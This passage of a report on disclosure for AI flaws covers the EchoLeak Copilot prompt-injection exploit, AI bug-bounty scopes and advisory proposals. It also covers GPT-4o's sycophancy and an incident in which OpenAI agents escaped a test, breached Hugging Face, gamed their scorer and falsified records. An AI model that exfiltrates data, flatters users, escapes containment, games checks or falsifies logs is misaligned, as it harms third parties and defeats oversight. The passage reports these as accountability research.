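The last claim is the hardest to check. Microsoft's advisory said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. But Gruss explained that Copilot would hide the source of the malicious instructions, so an attack might have left victims no evidence to find. Only an assessor with access to Microsoft's server logs could confirm the claim.

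CISA can add a flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities if the flaw has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy exists. CISA marked EchoLeak's exploitation as "none" in June 2025, and the entry was the same in November 2026, according to official records reproduced by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. This means CISA knew of no attacks, though some may still have occurred.

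Outsiders can also follow later edits. The change log in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that on the day of publication CISA rated the flaw's technical impact "partial" and Microsoft classed it as command injection. Three days later CISA had raised the impact to "total", and Microsoft has since moved the flaw to a broader category of injection. Both edits are easy to find. Changes to the compliance framework on Anthropic's trust portal are not, because the earlier versions are gone.

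### Calculating the severity score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns eight judgments about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Vendors publish the score along with the judgments, which are written as a line of abbreviations called a vector. GCVE reproduces Microsoft's vector for EchoLeak, which includes "AV:N", meaning that the flaw can be exploited over a network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, made its own assessment and disagreed with Microsoft on two of the eight judgments.

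| Judgment | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: where the attacker can be | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Action needed from the user | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Scope: whether the harm spreads to other components | Changed | Unchanged |
| Loss of confidentiality | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
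| Loss of integrity: tampering with data | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Loss of availability | None (0) | None (0) |

The numbers in brackets are constants from the CVSS specification, and NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* shows how to combine them. The first four give the exploitability, or how easy the attack is:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.887

The three losses give a base value for the impact:

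1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) ≈ 0.657

Because Microsoft judged that the scope changed, the formula adjusts this value as follows:

7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 4.717

A changed scope also multiplies the total by 1.08:

1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) ≈ 9.293

CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, which gives Microsoft's 9.3. Scores of 9.0 and above count as "Critical".

NIST counts no loss of integrity, so its base value is 0.56. It also treats the scope as unchanged, which makes the impact 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.595. Adding the exploitability gives 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5 and rates only as "High".

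NIST's score would have been 8.6 if it had changed only its judgment of scope, or 8.2 if it had changed only integrity. EchoLeak is therefore "Critical" only if Microsoft was right on both points. The case that the harm spread beyond one component is decent, because Copilot accessed emails and files that other Microsoft services store. The case for tampering is less obvious, because public accounts of EchoLeak are about stolen data.

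Microsoft's full vector has three more entries, for whether exploit code exists, whether there is a fix, and how certain the flaw is. Microsoft marked the exploit code "unproven" and the fix "official", which lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.1 (9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95, rounded up). A critic could object that Aim had a working attack. Marking the exploit code "proof of concept" instead would raise the score to 8.4.

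Two organizations can publish scores almost two points apart for the same flaw, and a reader can find the exact judgments that caused the difference. Nobody outside OpenAI could trace the GPT-6 Astra system card's 99.79% score for resisting prompt injection to the judgments behind it.

### What a customer can decide

Customers who install software themselves can use an advisory to decide quickly whether to patch tonight or wait for the next maintenance weekend. They can compare their version with the affected ones and see whether attackers are already using the flaw. If they can't patch, the vendor may suggest switching off a feature in the meantime.

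Customers had much less to do about EchoLeak. Microsoft had already changed its servers, and it published the notice purely for transparency, as heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reported. A customer could still search its email for suspicious messages from before the fix, or keep Copilot away from its most sensitive files. It could also ask other vendors whether the same attack worked on their AI assistants. Gruss thought it might affect Salesforce's Agentforce and assistants connected to other applications through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol.

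An advisory covers one flaw in one product, but similar flaws can exist in others. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison calls EchoLeak an extended variant of prompt-injection attacks already seen in a dozen products. In these attacks, a model retrieves private data and puts it into a web address that leads to the attacker's server. Any system that handles private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out is at risk. Gruss thinks the lasting solution is to redesign agents to separate trusted instructions from untrusted material.

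Customers therefore should not have taken "fixed" to mean that Copilot was safe from hidden instructions. In the following months, Microsoft assigned CVE identifiers to at least two more flaws through which Copilot could disclose information, listed in STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) and *CVE-2025-59252* (2025). A buyer can find all three flaws by searching for Copilot's CVE identifiers, but the "Zero findings" headline about Copilot's ISO certificate would not have given them a reason to look.

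Some of the information automatically attached to an advisory makes little sense for a hosted product. GCVE lists a forecast, dated November 16, 2026, that gives EchoLeak a 7.2% chance of exploitation within 30 days, higher than for about 94% of other flaws. Attackers may well still try it, but Microsoft had fixed the flaw about 18 months earlier. A customer that used this number to prioritize repairs would waste time on a flaw it could not repair itself.

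### Effects on vendors and customers

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested whether public disclosure makes vendors patch faster. They combined records from CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, with data from SecurityFocus, a site that published them. For each flaw, they looked at when it became public and when the vendor released a patch. Disclosure made a vendor that had not yet fixed a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws.

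This is good evidence that publicity changes vendors' behavior. However, finders did not choose at random which flaws to publish, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of flaw that becomes public early. The data also come from a period when most customers installed software themselves, and a company that can quietly repair its own servers may feel less pressure.

Disclosure can also help attackers. In a 2006 study of attack data, *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that attacks spiked when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, then gradually declined. A patch shows attackers where the flaw is, and they can use it against customers who have not installed the patch. This risk is the main argument for giving vendors some time before publication. It applies less to EchoLeak, because Microsoft's fix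 reached every customer at once.

CISA's catalog is meant to get customers to fix flaws faster. A 2021 directive ordered US civilian agencies to fix listed flaws by set dates, and many private companies use the list voluntarily. Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for security weaknesses, reported in 2024 that organizations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws in the catalog and 621 days to fix others. Even 174 days is a long time, because CISA lists flaws that attackers are already using. Those flaws would get attention anyway, so the listing probably did not cause all of the difference.

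Together, the studies suggest that specific, public information makes companies act sooner, but they do not show that an advisory program makes the next product safer at release.

### Disputed scores and silent fixes

Severity scores are less objective than a number like 9.3 suggests, because specialists applying the same written rules can disagree. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for CERT/CC as of 02/09/2023* (2023) reports that NIST and CERT/CC agreed on 228 of 272 individual CVSS values (83.8%). NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Spanish National Cybersecurity Institute, S.A. (INCIBE)* (2022) reports that NIST and INCIBE agreed on 254 of 320 (79.4%). Final scores can differ widely even when most values match, as they did for EchoLeak, where Microsoft and NIST agreed on six of the eight values.

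The scores for the two later Copilot flaws vary in the same way. STAR Labs lists one at 9.3, with the same vector Microsoft chose for EchoLeak. The other scores 7.5, with the same eight values NIST chose for EchoLeak. The flaws may really differ in these respects, but the published descriptions are too short for an outsider to tell. Microsoft's description of EchoLeak in the CVE record, for example, is one sentence.

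A more serious weakness is that a vendor can fix a flaw without announcing it. In June 2022 Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security company Tenable, accused Microsoft of "silently" patching one of two flaws that Tenable had reported in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and of playing down the risk, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft*. Researchers can often detect an unannounced fix in installed software by comparing the program before and after an update, but they can't do that with a server they have no access to. Yoran could make the accusation because Tenable had found the flaws itself.

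Cloud companies used to see no need to tell customers about a flaw if there was nothing for them to install, as Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledges. In that announcement, Microsoft promised to issue CVE identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to act. EchoLeak has a public record largely because of this change. The record is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service", which Microsoft uses for flaws that require no action from customers.

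Microsoft's promise has limits, because Microsoft decides which flaws are critical. Under the CVE program's rules, which Microsoft quotes, vendors only "SHOULD" disclose a flaw that could cause significant harm, so a vendor that doesn't disclose one has not clearly broken a rule. Microsoft urged other vendors to consider how the same rules affect their products. An AI company that never issues a CVE identifier may have excellent security, or it may not be disclosing its flaws.

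Microsoft is one of many vendors that the CVE program authorizes to assign identifiers to flaws in their own products, write the descriptions and propose the severity scores. This is efficient because the vendor knows the product best, but it gives the vendor a lot of influence over how bad the flaw looks. In EchoLeak's case, Microsoft gave the higher score, so there is no sign that it was minimizing the problem. Someone who reports a flaw and disagrees with the vendor can take the dispute to the organizations that oversee the program, but this is impossible when only the vendor knows about the flaw.

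### The CVE program and the US database in late 2026

The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit, operates the CVE program under a contract with CISA. The contract almost lapsed in April 2025. CISA extended it by 11 months, to March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*. The US government has always been the program's only funder, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes that other countries share the cost. Databases elsewhere would currently provide little backup, since the European Union's, for example, is built on CVE identifiers.

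The program survived, but its workload has grown sharply. By mid-September 2026 it had published more than 67,000 identifiers for the year, and forecasters expected 96,000 by the end of December (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). The total had passed 100,000 by November 18 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). If both counts use the same method, the weekly rate in those two months was about double the rate earlier in the year. O'Flaherty attributes much of the growth to researchers who use AI to find flaws.

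NIST has had trouble keeping up for longer. Its staff add scores and product names to the records in the National Vulnerability Database, but they sharply cut back this work in February 2024, and thousands of records piled up without those details. Submissions to the database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026). In August 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernize the database now that AI finds many of the flaws (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek) proposes four structural changes to the whole system.

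CISA published its own plan in September, promising a "Quality Era" after years of growth. Experts told Starks they liked the aims but doubted the details. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on product identifiers, said the plan did nothing about the main problem, a "huge and growing percentage" of new records with no machine-readable software identifier. Without one, a company's scanning tools cannot match the flaw to its software, so somebody has to do it by hand. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck complained, as outsiders do about AI developers, that CISA could already measure many of its proposed signs of success but did not publish the results.

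Users of the databases have similar complaints. *VDB Woes* (Jericho, 2026) lists slow updates, conflicting information and missing flaws as the most common. Even the better records are uneven. GCVE gave Microsoft's records a B, or 82 out of 100, based on 4,921 records from the previous 180 days, or about 27 a day.

The program's legal position was also unsettled. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that a measure planned for the 2027 defense bill would write CISA's role into law (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials warned in August that rigid rules could stop the program from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). In October, CISA's head of vulnerability response, Lindsey Cerkovnik, announced that she was leaving the agency after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability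 response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

Customers can still rely on a CVE identifier to name a vulnerability, but the score, the product list and the speed of publication deserve more caution than they did a few years ago. The identifier would also be the hardest part to replace, because so many other tools and databases depend on it.

### The features that do the work

Advisories are useful despite these problems because of six features, most of which could exist without a government database.

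- A shared identifier lets people who have never met pool what they know. Aim, Microsoft, NIST and CISA all attached their findings to CVE-2025-32711, and a reader could see where they disagreed. Customers of Delve had no such way to compare their SOC 2 reports until somebody leaked them.
- A named version tells customers whether the flaw is theirs and gives researchers a fixed target.
- A reproducible fault takes the argument out of the realm of opinion. Microsoft did not have to trust Aim's reputation, because its engineers could try the attack.
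- A finder independent of the vendor knows about the flaw whatever the vendor decides to publish, which makes it much harder to keep quiet.
- A deadline limits how long the vendor can delay. Without one, "we are still working on it" can be true forever.
- A visible remedy lets outsiders test whether the vendor solved the problem, and they sometimes find that it did not.

EchoLeak had only some of these features. Its advisory had a dash in the version field, Aim did not hold Microsoft to a fixed date, and the fix was on servers that outsiders could test only by trying the attack again. Microsoft's claims could still be checked because an independent team had a working attack. For AI products that run on the vendor's servers, the independent team and the working attack are probably the most important features, because a company cannot easily remove them by keeping its systems closed.

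Reproducibility is harder to establish for an AI model than for most software. The same malicious email might succeed only three times in ten, so a vendor that tried it twice could honestly report that nothing happened. CVSS doesn't record how often an attack works, and its measure of attack complexity has only two values, low and high. An advisory about dangerous model behavior would need to include a success rate and the number of attempts, as well as a description of the attack.

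## Reporting flaws and incidents in model behavior

Someone who finds a software flaw in an AI product can report it to the vendor, perhaps earn a reward, and sometimes see it published with a CVE identifier. Large AI companies also accept reports of harmful behavior by the model itself, but they pay for only a few kinds, and no equivalent of the CVE program exists to give these reports shared identifiers.

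### What the bounty programs accept

OpenAI's security bug bounty paid rewards for 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That March, OpenAI (2026) added a program for safety problems that are not conventional security flaws, mostly involving agents. A researcher can earn a reward for text that hijacks another person's agent and makes it leak data or do harm, if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it is high. An attack that works 30% of the time would not qualify, even though a criminal who emailed it to 1,000 people could expect about 300 successes.

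Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI pays for the most dangerous ones through a private program, with up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety challenge. Other harmful behavior may earn a reward if it leads directly to harm and OpenAI could take a discrete step to fix it. A tendency to flatter users would probably fail the second condition.

Anthropic similarly excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations in the policy it posted on the bounty platform HackerOne on May 7, 2026. It asks people to report such problems by email, with enough detail to reproduce them. It has paid invited participants for jailbreaks, most recently in a program it opened in May 2025 to test the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

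Google's AI bug bounty program, launched in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* explains that Google wants these problems reported through the product's feedback feature. Google therefore directs a researcher who has carefully studied a dangerous behavior to the same channel as a user who disliked an answer.

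Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000 for security flaws. Reports of harmful content usually earn nothing, but researchers can submit them as "AI derived harm" through the same portal. Microsoft refers people who find a flaw in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. That makes sense for getting the flaw fixed, but the person who finds a problem often can't tell whether the model or Microsoft's software around it is the cause.

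| Company and date of rules | Behavior that can earn a reward | Other behavior | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Agent hijacks that work at least half the time; some other harms; biology jailbreaks by invitation | Ordinary jailbreaks out of scope | Safe harbor for good-faith security testing |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Jailbreaks, in separate invitation-only programs | By email | No legal action over research that Anthropic judges to be in good faith |
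| Google, October 2025 | None for jailbreaks, prompt injections or alignment problems | Feedback in the product | Not stated in press accounts |
| Microsoft, April 2026 | Manipulation of the model that affects other users' security | Through the portal, usually unpaid | Safe harbor under separate terms |

These four companies are more open than most. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that only 16% of vendors specified which AI problems they would accept reports about. Another 44% did not mention AI in their policies, and 39% dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive them. Vendors and researchers concentrated on technical flaws, but most of the real incidents in the study involved harmful content, which the large programs mostly exclude.

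### Permission to test and publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft do not promise in their rules to publish a list of the behavior reports they receive. Outsiders therefore can't see how many people reported a problem or whether the company did anything about it.

People who find flaws can publish their results, but sometimes only with the company's agreement. Anthropic supports researchers' right to disclose what they find, but asks them not to share it with anyone until the company gives written permission. Its policy sets no deadline for giving that permission, although it also refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. Google's Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, whether or not the vendor agrees.

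Legal protection is also less settled for safety research than for security research. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, CyberScoop reports. But many people who test a chatbot's behavior worry more about losing their account than about prosecution. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. Anthropic's promise not to take legal action does not rule out a ban, which would prevent a researcher from repeating the test.

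In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor that companies can adopt for good-faith testing of AI systems. The field for this safe harbor is blank in Anthropic's May policy, so the policy doesn't indicate that Anthropic has adopted it.

### Two proposals for a behavior advisory

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard flaw report that anyone could file about a general-purpose AI system. The finder would identify the system and version, describe the behavior, explain which policy it violates, and estimate how common and how severe it is. If the behavior varies between runs, the finder would attach examples, the test materials and a statistical argument. The paper also recommends that companies protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and that a coordination center pass each report to every developer whose models may have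 the same flaw.

*Blueprints of Trust*, a 2025 paper by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, proposes a "hazard-aware system card" that the vendor would update throughout a product's life. The card would list known hazards, the safeguard against each one, and the flaws fixed in the current version. Each hazard would have an identifier such as ASH-2025-0023, where ASH stands for "AI Safety Hazard" and is followed by the year and a running number. Instead of a severity score, the card would give the probability that the hazard occurs for a given input, because the harm depends on where a customer uses the system.

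In their example, users of an imaginary health chatbot discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by framing questions around celebrity wellness trends. The vendor assigns the hazard the number ASH-2025-0142, strengthens a filter, changes the chatbot's instructions, and publishes version 1.3 of the card with an entry linking the changes to the hazard. A hospital's software could read the card automatically and block installation of any chatbot version with an unresolved hazard.

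This would be a big improvement on a trust portal. But in the example changelog, the vendor reports that it strengthened the safeguards and omits the most useful number, which is how often the trick worked before and after. Customers could not check the linked incident report for it, because that report is internal.

Vendors would also have a lot of control over the log. Sidhpurwala and colleagues define a hazard as unexpected behavior outside a system's declared intent and scope, and the vendor writes that declaration. They suggest that vendors assign their own identifiers until a central body exists. They admit that this could cause overlapping numbers and confusion, though they consider it better than having no identifiers. They are probably right, but only if someone outside the company can also file a report. The two proposals would work best together, with the finder's report as the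 first entry and the vendor's card as the reply.

### A specimen report: GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it agreed with nearly everything. They posted screenshots of it praising absurd business plans and supporting a person who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what had happened in two posts. The longer one is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

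| Field | Entry | Can outsiders complete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | None | No, since nobody issues them |
| System and version | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, after the update completed on April 25, 2025 | Partly; ChatGPT users saw no version number |
| Behavior | Flattered users, validated doubts and anger, encouraged impulsive acts | Yes |
| Policy violated | OpenAI's Model Spec, which tells models not to be sycophantic | Yes |
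| Examples | Users' screenshots | Yes, though often without the full conversation |
| Rate | Not in either post | No |
| Severity | OpenAI cited risks to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior | Only as a judgment |
| Cause | Several training changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Only from OpenAI's account |
| Remedy | New instructions on April 27; return to an earlier version from April 28 | Yes |
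| Test of the remedy | No before-and-after figures in either post | No |
| Other vendors' models | Unknown | Yes, by running the same test on them |

The public record explains what happened in April 2025 well but has little information about how often it happened. Outsiders could have measured the rate by sending the model a few hundred fixed prompts. They had about three days before the rollback, after which nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the measurement.

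OpenAI also disclosed that, before release, some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly "off". It launched the model anyway because its other tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no test for flattery then. A standard form would not have forced OpenAI to listen to the testers, but a count of how often the model endorsed a bad plan would have been harder to dismiss than a vague unease.

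### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Unlike most software flaws, a harmful behavior may appear in one run and not in the next, so a vendor can easily miss it. If the behavior appeared in 30% of runs, a vendor that ran the test twice would miss it about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

The finder can deal with this by reporting a rate and a margin of uncertainty instead of a yes or no. If the behavior appears in a share *p* of *n* independent runs, a standard 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

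(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

Suppose Heron, the imaginary chatbot, endorses a dangerous plan in 30 of 100 runs, which gives an interval of 22% to 40%. After a fix, it does so in 3 of 100 runs, which gives an interval of 1% to 8%. The fix almost certainly helped, but the behavior has not gone away. OpenAI's 50% rule is a problem because it doesn't specify a number of attempts. By the same formula, an attack that works in six of ten tries has an interval of 31% to 83%, which is too wide to establish that the attack qualifies. Sixty successes in 100 tries would be just enough.

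Companies can change hosted models without renaming them, so people who report a flaw should record the date, the settings and the full conversation. Microsoft already asks for a conversation ID, which helps its engineers look up the conversation and reproduce the problem. Other researchers could check the flaw only if the company kept the old version available or published its own measurement.

The same behavior can also appear in many companies' models, because developers use similar training methods and data. Twenty separate reports about flattery would hide the common problem. A shared identifier for the behavior, with a measured rate for each model, would work better than a separate identifier for every product. The coordination center that Longpre and colleagues propose could maintain these shared records. It would have to be careful with jailbreaks, since each additional company that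 receives a working method could leak it.

The most awkward difference is that retraining rarely removes a fault completely. GPT-4o was unusually easy to fix because OpenAI could restore the old model. More often, a developer makes the behavior rarer, and people later find another way to trigger it. In the health chatbot example, the vendor's team calls the celebrity trick a new variant of a known hazard. An accurate advisory would therefore use "reduced" more often than "fixed", and the vendor would rerun the same test on each new version.

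People can also disagree about whether a behavior is a fault, and some users evidently enjoyed the flattery. The best response is to judge a model against its developer's published rules, as in the specimen, but this works only if the rules are clear.

### The Hugging Face attack as a disclosure case

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a far more serious failure of model behavior than the flattery, and the public record of it is much fuller. OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test, got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

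| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing |
| June 27 | After an alert, on-call staff found similar activity but advised that the test need not stop | Nothing |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI responded to an outage the agents had caused, then resumed testing | Nothing |
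| July 11–13 | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | Nothing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent | The attack, but not whose agent it was |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The source and a short account |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR published separate reports | The scale, the missed warnings and much of the agents' reasoning |

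Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack and what the company repaired, and admits that the company didn't know which model was behind the attack. When Hugging Face staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used an open-weight model instead.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. On July 19, an alert about later activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to investigate. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the agents to the breach. OpenAI disclosed this on July 21, five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted.

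One day is quick, but in that first post OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which readers could easily take to mean that OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face by itself. The August chronology shows that Hugging Face's disclosure came first, and that comparing findings with Hugging Face helped confirm the link between the activity and the attack.

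Other AI executives pressed for details, and on July 24 OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune (2026). It published the report 33 days later. OpenAI conceded in the accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that early signs "should have triggered an earlier response". It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, an estimate that only an assessor with OpenAI's records could check.

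### What METR's investigation added

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Until then the public had thought one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

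OpenAI wrote in July that the models were looking for the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how it was scored, because many had impossible tasks and were trying to trick the scorer. Hiding the solutions better would not have removed that motive. OpenAI's August summary includes the agents' reasoning about the scorer but still calls the search for solutions a primary driver.

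The investigators were two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and unedited reasoning, largely with the help of AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". Some agents had also tried to falsify their own records, which further weakened the evidence. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated.

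OpenAI set the scope of METR's work, and the period covered ended on July 13. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and how well OpenAI had investigated and responded. The public therefore has only OpenAI's explanation of why nobody acted on the warnings in May and June. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the general terms of the work. METR says its report notes where any information important to its conclusions is missing.

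METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, which is a weakness of voluntary access. But OpenAI twice invited the team back, the second time to provide fuller data after METR had pointed out gaps. The result is much better than OpenAI's account alone would have been.

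### What a reader of the trust portal would have learned

On November 16, 2026, four months after the attack, the updates on OpenAI's trust portal included nothing about it. The newest SOC 2 report covers the year to June 30, which ended about a week before the agents began the attack. The warnings in May and June fall within that year, but OpenAI describes the report as covering its products, and the agents were working in a research environment, so the accountant may have had no reason to look there.

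The reader would have found the notice about reasoning models that exploit loopholes. OpenAI blames the attack on this general behavior, but nothing on the portal links the notice to the attack.

OpenAI could fairly defend leaving the incident off the portal, which covers customers' data and the availability of its products, because the incident affected neither. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that customers use, took part in the attack, although without the safeguards it has in OpenAI's products. OpenAI could have told customers by adding one line to the portal's list of updates, with a link to the August report. A customer who relied on the portal would have had to learn about the incident from the news, which by then included coverage of a lawsuit by California.

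In this incident, OpenAI used the usual system to report the software flaws its agents had found in another company's product, and at least one flaw has a CVE identifier. There is no equivalent register for the behavior of the agents, which left their task and attacked a third party.

### What incident databases hold

Public databases record some AI incidents. The best known is the AI Incident Database, in which editors group news stories and submissions from the public into numbered incidents that researchers can cite. These incidents range from deepfake fraud and self-driving car crashes to dangerous advice from chatbots. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news coverage. Both help people learn what kinds of harm occur.

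Incident databases are poor sources for how often harm occurs. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The increase could mean that AI systems failed more often, that more people used them, or that reporters paid more attention. Nobody can calculate a rate without knowing the total number of conversations or tasks. A vendor with many entries may just have many users. The finding that most incidents involve harmful content may also partly reflect how incidents are collected, since a journalist can see a shocking answer but not an agent's behavior inside a laboratory.

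Nobody knows what share of incidents the databases contain, but they miss those that companies don't disclose. OpenAI's staff had seen its agents break their restrictions in May and June, but OpenAI disclosed this only after the Hugging Face attack, so no database could have included those events before then. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of other cases of misbehavior across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

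## Evidence from crash reports and restaurant grades

AI incident databases do not show how often AI systems fail, but outsiders can calculate a crash rate for Waymo's driverless taxis because Waymo publishes its mileage and has to report its crashes to a regulator. Researchers have also used hospital records to study whether another form of disclosure, restaurant hygiene grades, prevents illness.

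### Checking Waymo's crash rate

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA publishes the data and looks for patterns that may reveal a defect. Waymo says operators like it must report every crash in which an airbag deploys or someone alleges an injury.

On its safety page, Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. As of November 25, 2026, the page covered 271.3 million miles driven without a human at the wheel, through June 2026. Visitors can download the mileage for each city and a list of crashes with NHTSA's report numbers. With these files, an outsider can check how often Waymo's cars are in crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle:

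1. Add up the mileage in Waymo's file.
2. Count the crashes that Waymo marks as airbag crashes, and note their report numbers.
3. Look up those numbers in NHTSA's data and confirm that an airbag deployed.
4. Search NHTSA's data for Waymo airbag crashes that are missing from Waymo's list, and find out why.
5. Divide the number of crashes by the mileage.

The fourth step is the most important, because a company that wanted to look safer would leave crashes out. Waymo excludes some crashes, such as those in which nothing touched its car, because they are also missing from police data on human drivers. An outsider who disagrees can add them back and recalculate.

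The summary figures on the page give the same rate by a shorter route. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the same areas have 1.61 airbag crashes per million miles, and that its own cars had 357 fewer than humans would have had over the same distance:

1.61 × 271.3 ≈ 437 crashes expected

437 − 357 = 80 crashes

80 ÷ 271.3 ≈ 0.29 crashes per million miles

That matches Waymo's published rate, which is 82% below the human rate. With 80 crashes, a 95% interval for the rate is about 0.23 to 0.37, so chance cannot explain the difference.

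This calculation only shows that Waymo's figures agree with one another. A better check is to match them to the crash reports that Waymo files with NHTSA. Waymo writes those reports too, but they are still useful because NHTSA can investigate a company that leaves crashes out, and other people usually know about a serious crash. For serious injuries, Waymo uses police reports obtained through public records requests, so the company does not control that evidence.

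The mileage is harder to confirm. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes data that California's utilities regulator publishes on Waymo's rides and miles in the state. Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area account for 55% of the miles on Waymo's page. The regulator's figures presumably come from Waymo's filings, but outsiders could notice if Waymo gave the regulator and the public different mileages.

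### The dispute over the human benchmark

The human crash rate is easier to dispute than Waymo's. Police never hear about many crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes, using an NHTSA estimate that 32% go unreported. That estimate is national and may not fit the cities where Waymo operates. Without the adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the airbag benchmark for unreported crashes.

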